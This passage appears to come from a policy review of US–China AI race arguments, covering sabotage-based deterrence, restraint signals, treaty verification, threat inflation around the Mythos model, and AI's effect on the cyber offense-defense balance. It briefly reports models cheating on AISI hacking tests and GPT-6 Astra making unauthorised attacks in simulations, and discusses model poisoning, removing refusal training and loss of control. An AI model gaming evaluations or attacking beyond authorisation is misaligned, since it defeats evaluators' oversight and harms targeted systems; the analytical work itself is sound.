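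Supporters of racing assume that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for that. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI and nearly twelve times the private investment. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication of models, researchers who change jobs, and Chinese firms that learned to do more with fewer chips. These figures are old, and they measure which answers people like, not how well the models hack. But the more recent IAPS estimate of a lead of about seven months also suggests that a rival could soon catch up.

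They also assume that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri gives two examples of regulators speeding up approvals. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under its supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. He also points out that China has its own rules, including security assessments for public AI services. He admits that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

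This is probably his weakest reply. The drug figures show that a good regulator is faster than a slow one, but they won't persuade a company that wants no regulator at all. One of his Chinese examples even supports the other side, because regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, almost all of the American lead as IAPS measured it. But Abiri reports that regulators approved most leading Chinese models within weeks once the paperwork was standard, so much of the delay may have come from setting up a new system.

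The last assumption is that being first adds more to a country's security than a hurried release takes away. Abiri thinks the opposite is true at every stage. Cheap models already help people spread disinformation and write malware. Within a few years they could help with biological weapons, and later there may be systems that nobody controls. A country that removes its safeguards to get ahead keeps its lead for some months, until its rivals have the same abilities, and then everyone is left without the safeguards. His detailed evidence on the near term is mostly about faked images and video, and his remedies suit that problem, but labels on synthetic content, for example, would not stop someone from running a hacking model on a private machine.

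He allows one exception, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing is an attempt at something similar, and it suggests that a country could use a short lead to make repairs and still keep its safety rules.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt's alternative to a new Manhattan Project was deterrence through the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would watch the others' AI projects and sabotage any that seemed about to give its owner dominance. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

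*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible international arrangements, describes how a state could escalate against a rival. It could begin with cyberattacks or "model poisoning" (tampering with the rival's model) and, in extreme cases, destroy data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone could be enough to make countries limit themselves.

For this to work, a state must notice a dangerous project in time. A government that wants to dominate the world and a company that wants to sell a better coding assistant both use large data centres full of the same chips. The signs that Katzke and Futerman list, such as electricity use and supply chains, would probably reveal a very large project, but they would reveal much less about what its AI could do. If a model suddenly began to improve itself in a known data centre, satellite images would show nothing new.

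The sabotage must also succeed. RAND's experts doubted that it would, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Models like Mythos Preview could make sabotage easier, but an AI company can use its own best model to find and repair flaws in its data centres before anyone attacks them.

Good security therefore undermines this form of deterrence. During the Cold War, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences because they might have weakened nuclear deterrence. The AI equivalent would be for countries to leave their projects open to sabotage. Nearly everyone who worries about theft advises against this, since an intruder who can damage a model can often copy it too. Supporters of this form of deterrence could answer that sabotage only has to cause delay and doubt, and that data centres are large buildings that a state could attack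 by other means.

Those other means risk escalation. If a cyberattack fails, the attacker must accept the rival's project or do something more violent. Katzke and Futerman fear that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because leaders will think they can keep the conflict small. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors think careful management can prevent this, as it did with nuclear weapons. But a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while an intruder's purpose is hard to read. A policy of sabotage would also give every major power a permanent reason to break into its rivals' networks, which is how Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma begins.

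Supporters of deterrence think the incentive to attack a rival's project will keep the peace, while Katzke and Futerman think much the same incentive will threaten it. The supporters' case would be stronger if governments had agreed beforehand which projects would provoke an attack, but reaching that agreement would require much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

### Signals of restraint

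A country that is ahead could instead try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is not enough, because a government that planned to trample its rivals would make the same promise.

Political scientists usually look for signals that require a sacrifice or risk a penalty, but Patell and Guest find that many of these fail here. The United States could spend a large sum to show good faith, but an aggressive government would gladly spend as much, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready. Penalties that apply only when a country breaks its word, such as public disgrace, work better in theory. But a country with overwhelming power may no longer care what others think, and AI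 might make it so rich that today's penalties look trivial. Leaders and their aims also change, so a rival might trust the current president and still worry about the next one.

Patell and Guest's more promising idea is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. It could put a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and an aggressor might capture the chips while attacking its rival. Patell and Guest admit that the idea is far outside normal security policy and that it is not obvious the United States should agree to it.

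Smaller steps would be easier. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. Each of these steps is weak by itself. But a rival is probably unsure whether AI can give anyone such dominance, whether the United States is about to get it, or whether Washington would abuse it. Given these doubts, modest signals may be enough to persuade the rival not to attack.

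Patell and Guest address how a country uses powerful AI and propose no limits on building it. Their measures could make war less likely, but a country that followed all of them could still build a system it could not control.

### What an inspector would need to see

Preventing that requires limits on development, and rivals will want proof that everyone is keeping to them. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspections could provide that proof. They think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from a country's ordinary economy, and they say inspections have historically worked under those conditions.

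An inspector would have to establish that no powerful AI systems exist beyond those the country has declared, and that the declared systems lack the forbidden abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Patell and Guest identify both requirements in discussing their own strongest guarantees.

Inspectors could check for undeclared systems mostly by monitoring hardware and electricity use, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a great deal of power. They could track where chips go, compare a data centre's power use with its declared work and look for hidden sites. This would be intrusive, and a government might refuse to reveal so much about its infrastructure. But it resembles other kinds of arms control, because the inspectors would be looking for objects that are hard to make and hide.

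It is much harder to check what a model can do or will refuse to do. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse, so an inspector would have to confirm that the model in use is the same one that passed the test. A close inspection could also reveal how to build a better model, which companies especially want to keep from foreign governments. Engineers have proposed chips that enforce agreed limits by themselves, but these may take several years to develop.

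AI hacking is especially hard to restrict. If the skill comes with general ability, as it did in Mythos Preview, a ban on it would also cover much ordinary commercial AI, and the clear line Katzke and Futerman draw between a superintelligence project and civilian AI would disappear. Limits on computing power also help less once a model exists, because no inspector could notice every job as small as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

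Limits on training could still stop countries from building much more powerful successors, at least for a while. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would last, because better methods will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 had already fallen from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Countries would therefore have to keep lowering a treaty's limits or treat the treaty as a way to gain time for safety research.

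### Does restraint reward the other side?

Supporters of staying ahead object that if one country holds back, the other wins. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Racing is so dangerous that each country would prefer to hold back, as long as it believed the other would too. They illustrate this with made-up scores, where a higher number is a better result for the country making the choice:

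| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

A country does best by matching its rival. Racing scores 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, and holding back scores 10 rather than 2 if the rival holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If racing against a rival that held back scored 12 instead of 2, racing would always be the better choice and this would be a prisoner's dilemma.

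The scores also show how much trust is necessary. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 10*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This low threshold depends on the 0 in the table, which is the score for holding back while the rival races. A government that thinks falling behind would mean the end of the state might put −100 there, and it would then need to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back. Two countries can both prefer a world without a race and still race, because neither can be that sure.

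Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, it will build. But if inspections could bring the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice, even if the United States cared only about its own survival.

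This is why most opponents of racing want conditional agreements, in which each side holds back only if the other does. The objection is a good reason not to stop alone and hope China follows, but it is weaker against a deal that either side can leave if it catches the other cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also appeal to self-interest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, and they think it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

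States can take some useful steps without an agreement. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been a disaster for the United States too. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make an AI system follow instructions better can also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Even so, a country would give up far less by sharing safety research than by halting its own development.

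The scores in the table depend mainly on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. A president who believes that American engineers can control whatever they build will give winning a much higher score, and will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. A government can learn from inspections whether its rival is racing, but inspections can't change its belief about how dangerous winning would be.

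## The case that the threat and the race are exaggerated

Supporters and opponents of racing mostly agree that AI hacking is a serious danger and that the United States and China are competing for the most powerful AI or soon could be. Sceptics think people exaggerate the danger, the race, or both. The two doubts are independent, so someone could accept everything Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview and still think China isn't racing.

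### Threat inflation

Doubts about official warnings of digital catastrophe are much older than Mythos. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) accused Washington of threat inflation, which political scientists define as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". They compared the warnings to the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials had claimed Iraq was close to getting nuclear weapons, newspapers repeated the claim, citing anonymous officials, and the vice president then cited the newspapers.

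Brito and Watkins found that much of the public evidence for a coming cyber disaster was weak. A 2008 commission warned that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day, but probing a network is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. In the bestseller *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described derailed trains, clouds of chlorine gas and thousands of dead. They suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and that hackers had caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil. Official investigators ruled out malicious software in the American blackout and blamed the Brazilian one on soot on the insulators.

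They did accept one example, Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Anyone with the skill could analyse its code, and there was good evidence of the damage. This was the kind of proof they wanted under their motto, "trust but verify". Even so, they thought Stuxnet showed only that such weapons were possible, and that it couldn't be used to estimate the odds of an attack on a power grid.

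Brito and Watkins's demand for checkable evidence has held up better than their doubts about the grid. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, also looks much like the peacetime infiltration that Clarke and Knake had alleged without proof. But no cyberattack has come close to killing thousands of people. The title of a reply to Brito and Watkins on Princeton's CITP Blog, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, probably sums up the evidence better than either side did.

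### What Senator Warner said

The best-known claim about Mythos raises the same problem. On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the Pentagon's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release.

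An anonymous official gave a narrower account on 23 June, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, and within hours the model had found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

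The official therefore confirmed the test, the sensitivity of the systems and the speed. The official did not confirm that Mythos broke into anything or that the flaws affected "almost all" classified systems. Warner may have repeated Rudd accurately or shortened a more careful briefing.

The claim changed further as it spread. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* turned Warner's "our classified systems" into systems managed by the NSA and Cyber Command. It also wrongly placed the hearing in the Intelligence Committee, where Warner is vice-chair. Social media posts dropped the context, and Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* corrected them, explaining that nobody had attacked the agency.

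Security specialists had good reasons for caution. A flaw may sit behind other defences, or be useless to anyone without an account on the network. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so a real attacker would first have to get inside. It is unclear from Warner's remark and the official's account what access Mythos had at the start. The official confirmed only that Mythos had found flaws, and Epoch AI saw a much less certain advance in finding flaws than in writing exploits.

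More than 100 security experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, made a related point in a letter that month asking the government to lift an order that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", Associated Press reported. This is a strong argument against singling out one company, but it gives little reason to be less alarmed, because if many models can do this work, many more people can misuse them.

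### A technology with many uses

An arms race is a contest in weapons, but most AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon. Companies use similar models to draft contracts, write software and search it for flaws. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. She found that even in these works, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. She cites Matthijs Maas, who made the general-purpose argument in 2019.

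The label affects how a government sees its rival's progress. A country has reason to worry if its neighbour builds more missiles, but it may benefit if the neighbour's electricity gets cheaper, since a richer neighbour buys more of its exports. If AI is mostly like electricity, China's progress is not in itself a threat to the United States, and it is hard to say what winning the race would mean.

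Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, also rejected the label "arms race" in a 2021 essay, partly because armed forces spent too little on AI for the term to fit. But he warned that competition could push armed forces to use AI systems before testing them properly. Hatz adds that scholars accept the AI race could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

The comparison with electricity is weakest for hacking, because a general model that can write exploits becomes a weapon as soon as its owner decides to use it as one.

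### Where the story of a race came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025, quoted by Rendall and colleagues) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A country can want a strong AI industry, as China plainly does, without trying to reach superintelligence first.

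*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, with the added claim that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. If so, Washington could slow the race with domestic rules, without Beijing's consent. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits hold either back.

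In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors studied how technology companies had used the story. One of them, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, set out much of the argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The method is historical. Liu follows what companies and their allies have said about China since 2017, in testimony, advertisements and policy papers, and sets it beside what they wanted from the government. Four of her cases show the pattern:

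| Year | Who | Claim about China | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Limits on innovation would put American firms behind Chinese ones | Fewer restrictions, for example on facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests |
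| 2025 | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Altman made his claim to American intelligence officials, one of whom later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 policy paper mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. Liu also quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

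Officials have used the story of an AI race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who expected AGI soon cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. Officials under President Trump who doubted that AGI was close cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible.

Liu's cases show that companies found the story useful, but they are weaker evidence that it produced the policies, because some officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Ben Buchanan, one of the officials she links to Biden's export controls, had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* years earlier. Liu accepts that some supporters of the story sincerely believe it. Her evidence that the story is mistaken comes from China's plans, such as a national AI strategy that never mentions AGI.

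Some opponents of racing share the sceptics' doubt that a race is under way. *Against racing to AGI* states that there is no race to AGI yet, even though some of those involved seem to think it has begun. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China has adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

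These critics all fear that talking about a race could help create one. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, academics and others who reject the arms-race framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Liu gives an example from a conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks was attending when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

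This fear also limits what the sceptics can claim. If talk of a race can start one, China may be racing now even if they can prove it was not in 2025.

### Who gains from alarm

AI developers gain from claims that their models are dangerous and that states are racing to build them. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable, and a government that believes it is in a race is more willing to help build data centres and relax rules. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the arms-race framing as "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the same criticism of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that Trump endorsed. It also warns that talk of AGI as a tool for global dominance lets companies shape regulation in their favour.

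When people are frightened of cyberattacks, security vendors sell more, intelligence agencies can ask for more money and authority, and legislators get attention and a new argument for bills they already supported. Brito and Watkins worried about a "cyber-industrial complex", in which the firms that sell security to the government also stir up demand for it.

The people with most to gain from warning about a danger often know most about it, because they work on it. Their interest makes their warnings weaker evidence, but it does not make the warnings false.

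An independent tester's warning is stronger evidence than a developer's if the tester is less likely to raise a false alarm. As a made-up example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that either source would report a real danger 90% of the time. If the developer would also report a danger 60% of the time when there was none, its announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If the tester would do so only 10% of the time, its report should raise the estimate to 90%. This is a good reason to give the British institute's tests of Mythos Preview more weight than Anthropic's own.

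Sceptics have interests too. Brito and Watkins were arguing against new regulation, and they worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that published several papers on exaggerated cyber fears (Technology Liberation Front, *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch*, 2012). Many of the people who signed the letter about Mythos use AI models in their security work. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also paid for some of the think tank work that Liu thinks helped to spread the idea of a race. Transformer discloses this, and Liu's criticism is more credible because it is aimed at her own funder's projects.

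### The missile gap

Brito and Watkins compared the cyber warnings to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 shows the effects of a mistaken estimate more clearly.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence knew little about how many missiles the Soviets were building, so it estimated how many they could build. In August 1958 officials estimated that the Soviets could have 100 long-range missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

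President Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted the missile gap. He resisted a crash programme but kept building missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and expand production capacity for the Minuteman missile. Both programmes had begun under Eisenhower, but the gap made a bigger build-up easier to justify.

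American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 the American estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the real number at about four. The gap was in America's favour, but the United States carried on building and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones.

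The US Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, which were the most accurate, but they also had an interest because they were competing with the Air Force for money. Anyone who ignored all interested parties would have discarded the most accurate estimates too.

The missile gap is a better warning against exaggerating the AI race with China than against exaggerating the threat of AI hacking. American analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians treated that as the number it would build. People make the same mistake when they infer that China must be racing to build superintelligence because it is able to build advanced AI. The fear of AI hacking, by contrast, began with a model that an American company had already built and others could test.

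### The cost of waiting for proof

The main reply to the sceptics is that proof may come too late. An accurate count of Soviet missiles came about four years after Sputnik. A government that took a year to confirm the danger would lose the whole seven-month lead that IAPS estimated. The evidence Brito and Watkins wanted came from Stuxnet, but only after it had damaged the centrifuges. Anthropic could not publish unpatched flaws as proof without helping attackers.

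Reassuring evidence also goes out of date quickly. A newer version of Mythos completed the industrial plant simulation that the first version had failed, and the attack on Hugging Face came a month after the security experts' letter.

Sceptics can answer that appeals to urgency also helped sell the Iraq war, when officials warned against waiting for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. Brito and Watkins saw a similar argument in Clarke and Knake, who suggested that evidence was lacking because Russia was saving its best cyberweapons for a real conflict. Such an argument can justify almost anything, because it counts a lack of evidence as support.

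How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. For example, a 5% chance of losing $1 billion justifies spending up to $50 million to prevent it. Basic defences easily pass this test. After Warner's claim, the advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) told organisations to isolate their systems and improve detection now, while they plan slower upgrades, which is good advice even if Warner was wrong. A national race to superintelligence needs much stronger evidence, because it costs far more and could provoke the rival it is meant to beat.

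Governments can also get evidence faster. The mandatory tests that Warner wanted before a model's public release would give sceptics some of the proof they ask for. The NSA could help others check Warner's own claim by publishing how many systems it tested, what access Mythos had at the start and how many systems the model entered. It could do so without describing any flaws.

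## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models, so even if the models are as good at hacking as Anthropic claims, it is unclear who gains more. The security dilemma between states is worse when attack has the advantage, so if AI helps attackers more, governments have more reason to strike first and some of the alarm of 2026 is justified. If it helps defenders more, a government can make itself safer by repairing its own systems without threatening anyone.

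Before current AI models arrived, Healey (2021) wrote in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers had held the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. AI could widen or close this gap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the shift may be hard to predict.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether asking which side is ahead is useful, since good policy would push the balance towards defence either way. This is sensible advice for engineers, but governments still need some idea of which side is ahead to decide how much to fear their rivals.

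### More searching

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Earlier scholars had often described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker having to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million.

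They applied the same idea to the search for software flaws. A flaw is a zero-day for the attacker only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them, and the defender's is enough to find *D*. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

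The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

In a simple illustration, a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker knows of 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender doesn't, which is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Eventually the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker few to use. AI makes searching less expensive, which raises *p* for both sides, so in this model it could help attackers at first and defenders later.

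The model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that programmers add no new flaws, and that extra effort keeps yielding discoveries at the same rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and found that the basic pattern still held.

Defenders would benefit if they and attackers found the same flaws, because defenders could fix them. In the past there was little overlap. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris in which attackers and defenders found the same flaws 9% of the time in young software and only 0.8% in mature products. If both sides use similar AI models, the overlap will probably grow.

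New flaws are a bigger problem for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to win decisively only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. AI now writes a lot of code, and some experts cited in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warn that it introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its work.

### Slow patching

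The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice somebody has to write a fix, and then every owner of the software has to install it. Suppose owners install fixes in time for only a share *r* of the flaws that defenders find. Attackers can then use 100*p*(1 − *rp*) flaws. This extension of the illustration gives the following numbers, rounded:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | Half installed | A quarter installed |
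|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 70 |

If owners install every fix, the attacker's stock of flaws rises and then falls as search improves. If they install half the fixes or fewer, the stock never falls, and every improvement in search helps the attacker.

Publishing a fix can increase the risk to owners who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the fix to learn about a flaw they had missed. If software has 100 flaws, an owner who installs no fixes would be exposed to 19 of them when attackers and defenders each find 10%, and to 99 when each find 90%. AI that finds more flaws can therefore make organisations safer if they install fixes promptly, but much less safe if they don't.

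*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the scaling result, which is reassuring only if companies invest in defence. The paper is mainly about "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new protections.

### What the British tests measured

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best independent evidence on AI's ability to carry out attacks. Its main simulation, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 computers. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network but no passwords, and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

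Four models show how quickly the results changed during the spring of 2026. The second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is an industrial plant.

| Model | Corporate network completed | Industrial plant completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

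GPT-5.5 had completed two of ten runs when AISI first reported on it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Failed runs often still completed many of the steps. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. In the plant simulation, the first Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence that industrial equipment was safe.

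AISI also sets models shorter, separate hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months, which means nearly a threefold increase each year. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly a sixfold increase each year.

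Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, so the test was too easy to show how capable it is. Only a little over a third of the task times were measured, and the rest were experts' guesses. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which made the models look weaker than they are. The pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out.

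The simulations leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. Nobody is watching the network, it has no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, which a real attacker would have to break into first. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, though many real organisations run such systems. In July it also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

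Most importantly, the tests have no AI on the defending side, so they measure how much attackers have gained but not whether defenders have gained more.

AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Once an open-weight model has a skill, no company can stop criminals from using it, so organisations that get early access to a frontier model may have only about half a year to use it before criminals can get a similarly capable one.

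### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in a post called *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber security, the highest in the company's safety rules. No OpenAI model had reached it before. Under the 2025 edition of those rules, a model qualifies if it can find flaws and build working exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

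That is a much higher bar than completing AISI's undefended network. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below, as a precaution in February, and reached Critical about seven months later. It was rating its own product, but the rating led it to restrict that product's use. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

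Like AISI's scores, the rating measures attacking skill. The same skill could help defenders, provided the right ones are in the small group. AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did, so defenders who use it also have to monitor it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and states already use AI in attacks. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes AI mostly as a way to make familiar attacks faster, larger and more convincing. A newer concern in the report is AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

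GAO gives two examples from 2026 of attackers using AI. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack and reportedly broke into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The owners had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. In June investigators found that attackers had built a lab where AI agents tested malware against different security products to learn how to avoid detection.

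AI seems to help different attackers in different ways. It saved work for the Chinese group that used Claude in 2025, which probably already had skilled staff, and it supplied some of the skill that the February attacker lacked. The February attack didn't need an unknown flaw, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days does not apply to it. Better passwords and a second login check would have protected its victims more than the best AI model for finding flaws.

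GAO also found gains for defenders, who use AI to search source code and to sift quickly through large amounts of network data. But the experts it consulted listed many obstacles, including cost, a shortage of people with AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems. AI tools can also give attackers a new way into a system. There is no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so it is hard for buyers to know what works.

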